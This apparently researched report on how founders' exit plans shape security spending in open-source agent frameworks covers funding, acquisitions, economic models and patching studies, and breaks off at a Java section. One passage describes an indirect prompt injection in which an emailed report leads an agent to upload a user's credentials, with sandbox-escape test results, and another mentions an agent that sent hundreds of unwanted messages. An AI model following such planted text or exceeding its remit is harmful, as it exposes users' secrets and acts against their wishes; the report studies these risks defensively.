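# How founders' exit incentives affect security and safety investment in open-source agent frameworks

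## What are open-source agent frameworks, and how do their founders make money?

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, data and credentials so that it can carry out tasks. The model itself only produces text, and the framework acts on some of that text, for example by running a command, sending an email or looking something up in a company's database. Many of the best-known frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code for free. Young companies write a good share of these frameworks.

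Such a company earns little or nothing from the free code. Its founders and investors count mainly on an exit, in which they turn their stake into money or a position through a sale, a stock listing, or the hiring of the founder or the team. If an attacker gets in through the framework, the people who installed it bear most of the loss. Economists call this an external cost, a loss that one party's decision causes and another party bears. Where such costs are large, they expect underinvestment, meaning less spending than would be best once the losses of users and third parties are counted. It is hard to establish whether the prospect of an exit makes this worse, partly because the founders of these frameworks have made their money in such different ways, and some have made none yet.

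### From a request to a command

One example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps or a command line. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose a user asks for a list of the files in a folder. OpenClaw passes the request to a language model, which may come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or another provider. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the tool is "exec", which runs commands, and the input is the command "ls -la". OpenClaw checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the command on the user's machine. The output goes back to the model, which produces either another tool call or an answer. Other tools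 read, write and edit files.

To work with anything beyond local files, the framework needs credentials such as passwords and API keys (long strings of characters that one program uses to identify itself to another). These are often stored in environment variables (named values that a program can look up while it runs) or in a plain text file called ".env". Microsoft's (2026) sample code for its Agent Framework, for example, includes the comment "credentials read from .env". The keys are therefore often on the same machine as the tool that runs commands, where the tool could reach them.

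That arrangement makes the following attack possible. An attacker emails a developer a project report containing a few lines that look like a system notice with setup steps. The developer asks the agent for a summary. Shan and colleagues found that, with some models, the agent follows the steps, copies the environment variables into a file and uploads them to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the machine, because the model fails to separate the text it should summarise from the instructions it should follow.

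The same researchers ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with six different models. Depending on the model, the agent withstood between 17% and 83% of them. When the researchers added their own layer that checks tool calls and asks a person to approve the risky ones, the best result rose to 91.5%. The agent did worst against attempts to escape the sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program or agent can reach, withstanding 17% on average. But in the baseline tests the sandbox was only a designated folder, and the researchers logged commands that reached outside it without blocking them. That 17% average therefore measures how often the models avoided such commands, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system could do much better.

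### Flaws, and the two kinds of spending

Besides prompt injection, which works through the model, attackers can exploit ordinary mistakes in the framework's code. The most serious of these mistakes allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine over a network. Agent frameworks are unusually exposed to this because they already include functions that run commands, and an attacker may only need to reach one of them.

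How easily a stranger can reach a framework depends heavily on its default settings, which determine how the software behaves if the user changes nothing after installing it. Two frameworks with nearly identical code could have different defaults. One might require a password and accept connections only from the machine it runs on, while the other might accept connections from anyone on the internet until the owner changes the setting.

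A reported security flaw in a widely used program normally receives a CVE, a public identifier made up of those letters, a year and a number. A project with few CVEs may be secure, or few people may have looked for flaws in it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter list, the KEV catalog, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used against real targets.

Security investment is the money and staff time spent preventing, finding and fixing flaws that outsiders can exploit. Some of OpenClaw's security investment has come from other companies. According to OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation, Tencent assigned full-time maintainers to security and stability and set up a direct channel for its internal security team to report vulnerabilities, and OpenAI supplied its Codex Security product to harden the code.

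Safety investment goes into limiting harm from the agent's own actions through approvals, permission limits, testing and logs. In 2026, n8n, a Berlin company whose software links applications into automated workflows, released a feature that requires a person's approval before the agent uses a tool, according to its *2026, built together*. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets developers attach logging or a content filter at every stage of a run.

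A framework without exploitable bugs could still do damage. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) mentions a user who gave OpenClaw access to iMessage and reported that it "went rogue" and sent hundreds of unwanted messages. No attacker was involved. Harrison Chase, co-founder of the framework company LangChain, said, "The agent's behavior is the hard part to control" (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). A good sandbox limits both attackers and misbehaving agents, which makes it hard to divide a company's spending neatly between security and safety.

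### Free code and where the money comes from

OpenClaw carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the code, provided they keep the licence notice. The software comes "as is", without a warranty, and the authors disclaim liability for what it does. Commercial owners write similar terms for unfinished products. IBM, for example, offers a preview of the framework Langflow "without obligation of support", according to DataStax's *Langflow visual builder* page. n8n's licence is "fair-code", as daily.dev notes, which means that the source is public but some commercial uses need permission, so strict definitions of open source exclude it.

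Since the code is free, companies usually earn revenue through open core, giving away a basic open-source edition and selling further features. LangChain gives away two code libraries, LangChain and LangGraph, and charges for LangSmith, a platform for running, testing and monitoring agents. CrewAI, whose free framework coordinates teams of agents, sells a platform with user roles and audit logs, according to its press release.

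Revenue of this kind takes years to build, and venture capital funds the company in the meantime. In each funding round, the company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price, and that price multiplied by the total number of shares gives the company's valuation. MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) lists one company's rounds from seed to Series C. Chase released the first code in October 2022 and founded LangChain with Ankush Gola early the next year, with $10m from a seed round led by the investment firm Benchmark. The company raised a Series A of $25m in February 2024, a Series B of $125m in October 2025 at a valuation of $1.25bn, and a Series C of $300m in November 2026 at a valuation of $3bn.

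If the $3bn includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the latest investors bought a tenth of the company, and shares from the year before had roughly doubled in price. That gain is on paper, because the $300m went to LangChain. Founders sometimes sell a few of their own shares during a late round, but they and their investors can't sell most of what they own until an exit. Venture funds also have to return money to their own backers, typically after about ten years, so they see a company that stays private and modestly profitable for good as close to a failure.

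Young open-source companies often have no revenue for investors to judge them by, so investors look at use. Two public measures of use are downloads and stars on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. A star is a bookmark that any account holder can add with a click. Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) reports that LangChain has 350 million downloads a month and has not disclosed its revenue. Buyers cite similar figures. When the business-software company Workday (2025) bought the framework Flowise, its press release cited "over 42,000 GitHub stars" as a sign of rapid adoption.

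Download and star counts are both rough measures. Automated systems download the same package again each time they rebuild a program, so 350 million downloads could come from far fewer people. Developers can also star a project without ever using it. Both counts show that developers have heard of a project, but they don't measure how well it is built.

### Four ways out

Founders talk about a stock listing more than any other exit, but none of the companies behind the well-known agent frameworks has listed so far. In a listing, the company sells shares to the public. Founders, staff and early investors can then sell their own shares on the market, usually after waiting about six months. The same company continues to maintain the code.

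In a sale, the buyer pays the shareholders when the deal closes, but often holds back part of the founders' share until they have stayed for a few years. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their money before founders and staff receive anything. LangChain's investors have put in $460m, so if they have the common version of these terms, they would receive all the proceeds of a $400m sale.

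Langflow's founders, Rodrigo Nader and Gabriel Luiz Freitas Almeida, had no outside investors to be paid before them. They built Langflow inside a self-funded consultancy, Logspace, according to Blocks and Files' *DataStax acquires Langflow to boost LLM development*. The database company DataStax (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would buy Logspace. IBM completed its purchase of DataStax the following year, according to DBTA's *IBM Officially Closes Acquisition of DataStax*. IBM's payment went to DataStax's shareholders, so Nader and Almeida gained from that sale only through any DataStax stock they held.

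After a sale, the buyer decides who works on the code. Constellation Research's *DataStax acquires Logspace and its Langflow platform* (2024) reported that the Langflow team would continue to run independently under DataStax, and IBM promised to keep supporting Langflow's community. Workday spoke of investing in Flowise's open-source foundation. These are statements of intent from the week of a deal. An open-source licence lets outsiders copy the code and continue developing it without the owner, but it doesn't require anyone to maintain it.

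Sometimes a buyer wants the team more than the product, and hires them with or without formally buying the company. It pays them in salary and in shares that they earn over several years. Investors get whatever the buyer agrees to pay for the company itself, which can be less than they put in. The old product may be left with no one to maintain it. None of the frameworks in the table below has had this kind of exit. The closest case is Spindle AI, an analytics company rather than an open-source framework, whose team was due to join Salesforce's Agentforce product group once the purchase closed.

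OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, took a fourth route by joining OpenAI. He announced the move in February 2026 and said that the project would move to a foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming "a huge company", but that he had already spent 13 years on one company and did not want another. OpenClaw had never become a business with investors, so it had no shareholders to pay. Steinberger's reward was the position at OpenAI, and he did not say how much it was worth.

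The OpenClaw Foundation, a US nonprofit, now employs full-time maintainers and relies on donations, some of them from OpenAI. Dave Morin chairs it, while Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to the directory of AI Engineer, a conference organiser. OpenAI therefore both donates to the foundation and employs the person with the most say over its code.

n8n's two recent deals were investments rather than exits. It raised $180m in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *SAP Integrates n8n to Scale Agentic AI for Enterprises*. SAP, the German software company, then invested in May 2026 at a valuation of $5.2bn. n8n (2026) presented this as a strategic investment with a commercial partnership, and the company remains independent. Its founder, Jan Oberhauser, was making the case for n8n at a conference two months later, as Stanciuc reported in *It can literally kill your company*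 (2026).

In the other deal, the payments company Block gave Goose, a framework it had developed, to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation. The code moved there in April 2026 (Neale, 2026). Nobody sold a stake in that deal, and CrewAI has not had an exit either. In July 2026, TrueUp, a database of technology companies, listed CrewAI as private and venture-backed, with $18m in total funding.

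The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Framework | Founder or originator | Funding | Present owner | Exit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Harrison Chase, Ankush Gola | $460m in four rounds | Private company | None | MoveTheNeedle.news |
| Langflow | Rodrigo Nader, Gabriel Luiz Freitas Almeida | Self-funded before the first sale | IBM | Sale to DataStax, agreed April 2024; DataStax's sale to IBM, May 2025 | Blocks and Files; DBTA |
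| Flowise | Henry Heng, with co-founders | Not stated at the sale | Workday | Sale, August 2025 | Workday |
| n8n | Jan Oberhauser | $180m in October 2025; SAP's investment in May 2026 | Private company; SAP holds a stake | None | PYMNTS; n8n |
| CrewAI | João Moura, Rob Bailey | $18m | Private company | None | AI Engineer; TrueUp |
| AutoGen | Microsoft | Microsoft's own budget | Microsoft | None | Microsoft |
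| Goose | Block | Block's own budget before the donation | Agentic AI Foundation | None; donation, December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| OpenClaw | Peter Steinberger | Donations | OpenClaw Foundation | OpenAI hired the founder, February 2026 | Steinberger; OpenClaw |

A framework can lose its maintainers without an exit. VentureBeat reported that when Microsoft introduced Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen in October 2025, it put AutoGen into "maintenance mode" and promised to continue bug fixes and security patches. The later notice on the project's GitHub page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, rules out new features and describes the software as "community managed going forward", but does not repeat the promise of patches. Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world and had no stake in AutoGen to sell, yet AutoGen's remaining users now have to find out who will fix it.

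## Why might a founder who plans to sell spend too little on security?

Microsoft stepped back from AutoGen without selling anything, so a planned sale can't fully explain neglected software. Long before agent frameworks existed, economists identified several reasons why software companies underspend on security, and most apply equally to owners who plan to stay. Planning to sell strengthens some of these reasons, though perhaps by less than one might expect.

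### Losses that fall on someone else

People take less care when somebody else bears the losses from their mistakes. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), compared how banks in different countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. Security spending is therefore a poor measure of security, for frameworks as well as banks.

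The company behind an agent framework is at least as well protected as the British banks were, because the usual open-source licence disclaims liability. A breach may still drive away customers, take up staff time and lower the company's value in a sale. The company's share of the loss also depends on who runs the software. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a vendor that hosts its own software bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. OpenClaw runs on its users' computers, so its developers bear the smaller share.

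Security can also slow growth. Anderson describes three features of software markets: a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, the first copy costs a lot but further copies cost almost nothing, and switching to a rival is expensive. Together these tend to produce one dominant product, so getting to market quickly is very important. Anderson sums up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets.

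While a company is competing for market position, it has to please outside developers as well as users, because the developers' add-ons make the product worth having. Strict security makes those developers' work harder. Windows 95, for example, came with little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), observe that platform companies commonly ignore security while they build their market position and later add too much of it to lock their customers in.

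The same pressure exists for agent frameworks. A framework that requires a password, a sandbox and approval for every command takes longer to try than one that works immediately. A developer may decide whether to give it a star after one afternoon, long before any breach.

The timing of a planned exit adds to this pressure. Anderson cites a result from network economics that a customer base is worth the total cost to those customers of switching to a competitor. A founder who sells once there are many users who would find it hard to leave collects that value, and the buyer pays for the security work left until version 3. The argument is weaker for open-source frameworks than it was for Windows, because users can leave the company more easily when they are free to copy the code, and several frameworks still compete.

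### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

If buyers could tell which software was secure, they could pay more for it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when they can't. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer equally likely to get either kind would offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and buyers soon notice, so the price falls to $1,000. The good cars disappear from the market even though some people would happily pay $3,000 for one.

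Anderson and Moore find the same problem in software, where buyers can't tell how secure a product is and often the vendor can't either. Free frameworks have no price that could fall, so they compete on features and speed. A team that spends three months on security falls behind on both.

The acquirer is the buyer that matters most to a founder planning an exit. If an acquirer can't tell a framework with $2m of security work from one without it, the acquirer will offer the same price for either, and the founder who paid for the work will be $2m worse off. Due diligence, the acquirer's examination of the company before the purchase, is supposed to reveal the difference.

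A certificate from an independent evaluator might help, but its value depends largely on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use itself. Under later schemes, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory and so had a reason to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. An audit that a founder commissions shortly before a sale deserves similar caution.

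### Releasing early and patching later

Flaws in an early version matter less if the company soon repairs them. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company's choice between fixing bugs before release and fixing them afterwards. Once the company has written a patch, supplying it to one more user costs almost nothing. A patch that costs $50,000 to write costs $50 per user if there are a thousand users, and 50 cents if there are a hundred thousand. A carmaker, by contrast, has to pay to repair each car. The larger the market a software company expects, the more it gains by releasing early with more bugs and fixing them later.

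Arora and colleagues also looked at two competing firms. The firm whose product offers customers more value releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also spends more on patches.

Companies don't necessarily release software too soon. In both the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* and the earlier one, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because it doesn't capture all of what users gain from having a useful program sooner. On this model, a founder who releases an imperfect framework early may benefit users.

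Users benefit from an early release only if the patches arrive later. In the model, the same firm releases and repairs the software. A founder who sells after 18 months benefits from the early release but leaves much of the repair cost to the new owner. If the buyer foresees that cost, it will deduct it from the price, so the founder still pays for the repairs. If the buyer can't see the flaws, the founder keeps the money, and users have to hope that the new owner will fix them.

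### Leaving the work to others

Users of open-source code could do the security work themselves, and some do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses why they tend to do too little. Each participant weighs its own effort against its own benefit, knowing that others may do the work instead. The outcome depends on how their efforts combine.

When users search shared code for flaws, their efforts add up. Varian found that in such cases the participant with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work, stopping at the point that suits it, while everyone else free-rides. If similar users keep joining, the amount of searching that would be best for the group rises, but the amount actually done stays the same. Suppose a thousand companies would each save $15,000 from a review costing $2m. Together they would save $15m, but no single company has a reason to pay for the review.

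One careless programmer can introduce a serious flaw, so the programmer with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of security for everybody. When programmers' costs differ, adding more of them makes the code less secure. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. An open-source project that takes pride in its number of contributors may be doing the opposite.

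Varian also considered what happens when one party moves first and the others can see what it did. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the first mover can do nothing and leave the work to someone else. The result is never more secure than if everyone had chosen at the same time, and it is sometimes less secure. A founder who publishes a framework is such a first mover. Large companies that depend on the code may then step in, as Tencent and OpenAI did for OpenClaw. A founder who plans to sell can also leave the work to a future buyer with more money and a bigger reputation to protect.

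### How much is enough?

To call spending too low, one needs some idea of the right amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out what a company should spend to protect a given set of information. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. Let v be the chance that the attempt succeeds if the company adds no security. A company that does nothing expects to lose vL. If it spends z, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

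[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each additional dollar prevents less loss than the one before, and they tried two families of curves with this property: S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend was always below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

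That figure is a maximum, and the best amount is usually well below it. In the first family with β = 1, for example, the best amount is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. If α is 0.00001, L is $400,000 and an attack is sure to succeed when the company spends nothing on security, the company should spend $100,000. That is a quarter of its expected loss, and it halves the chance of a breach.

Suppose the same breach would also cost users $1.2m, bringing the total loss to $1.6m. The formula now gives $300,000 as the best amount to spend for everyone together, but a company that counts only its own loss would still spend only $100,000. Suppose also that the founder expects to bear just a quarter of the company's loss, because the company will probably have failed or changed hands by the time of a breach. The founder then counts a loss of $100,000 and does best by spending nothing on security, since even the first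 dollar spent would prevent no more than a dollar of that loss.

Gordon and Loeb assumed one threat in one period, a company that is indifferent to risk, and a loss too small to be catastrophic. They also assumed that the company already has some security and can add more in small steps. But a framework company with five employees may have nobody working on security, in which case its first step is a whole salary. Gordon and Loeb note that if such fixed costs are large enough, the company should spend nothing.

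The 37% ceiling also does not hold in general. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed a curve that meets all the original conditions and makes it worth spending up to half the expected loss. If one condition is slightly relaxed, the share can come close to 100%. This happens when a fixed sum removes the threat completely and each dollar up to that sum removes about the same amount of risk. Requiring a password by default might be roughly this kind of fix, since it shuts out a whole class of attackers at a known price. The comparison between the founder and everyone else still holds, because Gordon and Loeb's finding that the best amount rises with the loss applies to any smooth curve with diminishing returns.

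They also found that it can be sensible to give up on the worst problems. With the second family of curves and the same values of α and L, security spending pays only if v is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it each improvement costs too much. A founder may think prompt injection is one of these problems. But the approval layer that Shan and colleagues added to OpenClaw improved even the best model's result, which suggests that some worthwhile measures remained.

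### What venture investors want

Investors have their own attitude to risk. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites data from a large backer of venture funds, in which about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds had more losing investments than the others. A fund that makes 20 equal bets, loses everything on 19 and gets back 60 times its stake on the last still triples its money. Missing that one success would have been ruinous, whereas saving a few of the failures would have added little.

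The fund's managers typically receive 20% of the profits and bear none of the losses, which makes risk even more attractive to them. Founders, however, have most of their wealth in a single company, so many would prefer a smaller and safer success. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors overcome this reluctance through an unspoken bargain. The founder pursues very fast growth, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job when the company struggles and find a soft landing if it fails. One growth strategy, blitzscaling, involves hiring people without vetting them, releasing unfinished products and neglecting compliance and other long-term risks. Customers and the public bear some of the resulting risk without compensation.

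Preferred shares have the same effect on founders. If investors are entitled to the first $60m from a sale, a breach that lowers the price from $55m to $40m costs the founder nothing. The founder gains only if the company sells for more than $60m, and so has a reason to gamble on reaching that price.

If this is right, founders may not be the main source of the problem. A founder without investors would have good reason to fear a breach, because it could destroy the one asset the founder owns. A fund with 20 companies can tolerate that risk more easily.

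The older and more common view is that investors restrain founders by sitting on boards, handing over money in stages and replacing managers who do badly. Broughman and Wansley reply that this supervision has weakened, citing a fall in the share of boards that investors control after a Series A round, from 37.3% in 2002 to 10.1% in 2017. Even close supervision might not help security much. Each round typically pays for 12 to 24 months, and the company needs to reach agreed milestones before the next one. Security is easy to postpone unless it is among those milestones.

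Broughman and Wansley write about corporate governance, and their leading examples are the scandals at Uber, WeWork and FTX, so applying their argument to software flaws is an inference. The argument also can't explain what happened at Langflow or OpenClaw before the first exit, because neither project had venture investors then. It fits LangChain, CrewAI and n8n better.

### An invented example

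This invented example uses round figures to show how large each of these effects might be. A company with a popular free framework is considering security work that costs $2m. The work would delay new features, lowering the chance of selling the company for $100m from 30% to 28%. This reduces the expected sale proceeds by $2m, bringing the total cost to $4m. Any sale would take place after 18 months. Without a sale, the company closes and its shares are worth nothing. "The founder" here means all the shareholders together.

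The security work cuts the annual chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. People keep using the code for five years, whatever happens to the company. An incident costs users $50m and the owner $20m.

Over five years, the work prevents 0.3 incidents on average (five times six percentage points). Users therefore save $15m.

The founder cares about the 18 months before the sale, when the work prevents 0.09 incidents. Each would take $20m off the value of the company, but this matters only if the company is sold, which happens 30% of the time. The founder's expected gain is 0.09 × $20m × 30%, or $0.54m. (Using 28% instead would make almost no difference.)

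A buyer that could measure security perfectly would also pay for the incidents that the work prevents after the sale. The founder would then count all five years and gain 0.3 × $20m × 30%, or $1.8m. That is still less than half the cost, so the founder would turn down work that would save users almost four times its cost.

The planned sale explains little of the underspending. A founder who intended to keep the company for all five years, with the same 30% chance of success, would value the security work at $1.8m and still turn it down. Planning to sell to an ignorant buyer lowers the work's value to the founder by $1.26m. The risk of failure lowers it by $4.2m, since an owner who was sure to survive would value the work at $6m and go ahead. None of these calculations includes the users' $15m.

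Legal liability would make the founder take some of users' losses into account. If the company had to pay half of those losses, or $25m an incident, and the buyer were again perfectly informed, claims from before the sale would add $2.25m to the founder's incentive to do the work. Later claims, which the buyer would factor into the price, would add about $1.6m, bringing the total to about $5.6m, enough to justify the work. But a young company may have no money to pay claims before its exit. If the early claims lapsed, the total would be about $3.4m and the founder would refuse again. If the buyer had to take them over, the total would be $4.05m, barely enough.

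| Whose calculation | Expected saving | Enough to cover $4m? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, with a buyer who ignores security | $0.54m | No |
| Founder, with a buyer who prices security perfectly | $1.8m | No |
| The same, with liability for half of users' losses but no money to pay before the exit | About $3.4m | No |
| The same, with money to pay | About $5.6m | Yes |
| An owner sure to survive and keep the company for five years | $6m | Yes |
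| Users | $15m | Yes |

The answer depends on the figures, and the two percentage points matter a great deal. Anyone who thinks security work makes a sale more likely will reach the opposite conclusion.

### The case for waiting, and other replies

Most start-ups fail, and security work on a product without users protects nobody. Suppose, in the example, that users abandon the framework as soon as the company fails, and that any buyer does the $2m of work on the day of the sale. Because a sale happens only 30% of the time, waiting costs $0.6m on average, which is $3.4m less than acting at once. But waiting also leaves 18 months of greater danger, a loss worth $4.5m to users and $0.54m to the founder. Acting at once is therefore still better for everyone together, by about $1.6m.

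But a new framework usually has fewer users at first. If an incident before the sale cost them $25m instead of $50m, the added risk from waiting would be only about $2.8m, and waiting would be better for everyone. So deferring security work isn't in itself a sign of underinvestment. It makes sense while few people use the product, provided somebody does the work later and users leave if nobody does. The last condition is doubtful for free code, which keeps running on people's machines after the company has gone.

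If founders delay security spending for this reason, audits, security staff and safer defaults should appear when use takes off, whether or not a sale is near. If they are waiting for an exit, some frameworks should reach very large numbers of users with unsafe defaults, and their new owners should inherit a backlog of old flaws.

A founder might also answer that a breach can stop a sale. In the example, an incident before the exit lowered the price by $20m. If it ended the whole $100m deal instead, the security work would be worth $2.7m to the founder. If the buyer also priced later incidents perfectly, the work would be worth $3.96m, almost exactly what it costs. If founders reason this way, security spending should rise in the months before a sale, and buyers should walk away or pay less after an incident. This is a serious argument, but it applies mainly to incidents that a buyer hears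 about. A founder who wants a clean record has a strong reason to fix a publicly reported flaw and less reason to look for new ones just before a deal. Fast repairs and little searching would be consistent with this motive.

Large customers may ask for security before they sign. If the work in the example raised the chance of a sale from 30% to 32%, the expected gain of $2m would cover its whole cost, and the founder would do it even without considering users. If so, companies that depend on sales to large businesses should have better security than companies valued for their stars and downloads, and their security should start improving around the time the first big contracts arrive. One would have to check what had improved, because a company can give customers the audit logs and user roles they ask for without changing the free code.

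Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, buyers and users of open-source software can inspect it before they choose. That ought to make hidden quality less of a problem than in closed software. But inspection takes work, and Varian's free riders will each wait for someone else to do it. Attackers can read the code as well. Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds thousands, but will probably miss the one the attacker found. (Anderson put the chance of catching it within a year at 10%, but these figures imply about 1%.) Anderson had Windows 2000 in mind, and agent frameworks are much smaller. A single change, such as a safer default setting, may also make many bugs harmless at once.

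If inspection works, outsiders should find serious flaws in popular frameworks soon after the code appears, and acquirers should pay less for bad code. How long each flaw went unnoticed is a better measure of inspection than the number of CVEs. Anyone can work this out for open-source projects, because the public change history usually shows when the faulty line was added.

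## What happened to security when other software changed owners?

Few agent frameworks have changed hands, and those sales are too recent to show much, but older software has changed hands for decades. When its security turned out to be poor after a sale, sometimes the seller had neglected it and the buyer inherited the flaws, and sometimes the new owner had neglected it. Occasionally, the buyer wanted the software in order to attack its users. A founder who skimps on security before an exit would leave the buyer with inherited flaws, so it matters whether each problem began before the sale.

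The most direct test of the theory would compare security at venture-backed software companies with security at similar companies without venture investors. Nobody appears to have published one. The nearest statistical evidence concerns hospital mergers, the speed at which vendors release patches, and the share prices of listed software companies.

### Data breaches around hospital mergers

American hospitals have to report data breaches to the government. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched these reports from 2010 to 2022 with the dates of hospital mergers. Because buyers don't pick their targets at random, Clement compared hospitals in the middle of a merger with hospitals that would sign one at least two years later, rather than with all others. The comparison covered the year before and the year after the signing.

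About 3% of the later-merging group reported a breach in that window, compared with 6% of the merging group. After adjustment for factors such as the target's size and profits, the estimated increase was 4.2 percentage points, though the data are consistent with an increase of about one to seven points.

The increase was clear only among the buyers. Breaches reported by the targets also rose, from 0.9% to 2.5%, but after the adjustments that difference could be due to chance. This counts against blaming sellers, because neglect before a sale should show up first at the hospital being sold. The estimated increase was slightly smaller for deals with financially troubled targets than for other deals (3.5 points against 4.6). Clement had expected those targets to do worse, but the gap is too small to mean much.

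Most of the rise came from hacking, which went from 0.5% to 2.6%, while breaches caused by employees barely changed. More than half of the increase in hacking came before the signing, when the two hospitals couldn't yet have begun to join their computer systems. Clement's main explanation is that news of a merger attracts hackers, who may assume that a buyer who can afford a hospital can also afford a ransom. Another possibility is that the head of technology at the hospital being bought expects to be replaced and puts less effort into fixing things. That would be close to the founder's problem, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

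The timing is also uncertain because the records date each breach by when it was reported, so an old breach discovered during the buyer's inspection would count as a new one. Clement replies that ransomware, which is hard to hide, made up more than a third of the increase before signing. For 2018 to 2022, two of the paper's tables contradict each other, giving the same estimates for hacking but with the labels "before" and "after" swapped.

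In 76 of the study's deals, the buyer was a private-equity firm or a property trust, and Clement found no significant change in breaches overall. None of the seven breaches in these deals involved hacking, but that isn't surprising, since at the rate for merging hospitals in general there would be only about two hacks in 76 deals. Private-equity firms usually buy whole, established businesses, so these deals provide little evidence about venture funds that own part of a start-up.

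The American Hospital Association (2019), in *Mergers help health systems keep patient data secure*, took the opposite view, citing a journalistic investigation that reported large health systems protect medical scans better. The association represents hospitals and has an interest in defending mergers. Still, both claims could be true, because a large organisation may ordinarily be safer but become more vulnerable in the year it absorbs a smaller one.

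### What makes vendors patch faster

A new owner can also change how quickly a product's flaws get fixed. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) studied flaws that several vendors had in common. When one vendor releases a patch for a shared flaw, attackers can use it to find the flaw in the other vendors' products. The threat of this disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days. Competition for the same customers, who can see which vendor is slow, brought them forward by 52 days on average. Vendors that sold more copies also released patches sooner, by about two and a half days for every 10% of additional sales.

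The later journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, again found that vendors patch sooner when other vendors share the flaw, even if those vendors sell to a different market. None of these studies compared companies before and after a sale. But they suggest that a buyer with many more customers for the product would patch faster, and that a buyer who already owned the main rival might patch more slowly.

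That second prediction may not hold for free software. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, examined web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. An earlier version, *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, used browser patches from 2009 to 2018 and found that vendors patched faster when fewer companies shared the market, although the benefit shrank when one of them became too dominant. Agent frameworks are also free, but browser vendors include some of the largest companies in the world and can afford permanent security teams, which a framework company with ten employees probably can't.

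Publicizing a flaw seems to speed up patching whoever owns the software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors released patches faster than the others. All of these studies measure time from when somebody has found the flaw, so a company that patches within days but never looks for flaws itself would do very well in them.

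### What a flaw costs shareholders

If investors heavily punished companies for insecure software, owners would have a reason to keep it secure whether or not they planned to sell. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, measured how share prices responded to 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed companies between 1999 and 2004. They compared each company's share price with what movements in the wider market would have predicted.

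The average loss was about 0.6% of the company's value. The percentage was higher for small vendors, in competitive markets, for severe flaws and when no patch was ready. The average loss in dollars was $0.86bn per announcement, which implies that the typical announcement involved a company worth about $140bn. The sample also came partly from newspapers, which tend not to report minor flaws, so an ordinary flaw probably costs less.

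A 0.6% loss for a company worth $100m is $600,000, far less than the $20m per incident that failed to persuade the founder in the invented example. An announced flaw is much less serious than a breach, and a small company would probably lose more than the average percentage. Even so, a founder can't count on investors to make security worthwhile. An acquirer as large as IBM or Oracle has even less reason to worry about investors' reactions, because a flaw in one small product would hardly affect its share price.

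### Java: an old default under a new owner

Sun Microsystems created the Java programming language and the software that runs Java programs. Oracle acquired both when it bought Sun in January 2010. The US Federal Trade Commission later said that more than 850 million personal computers had Java.

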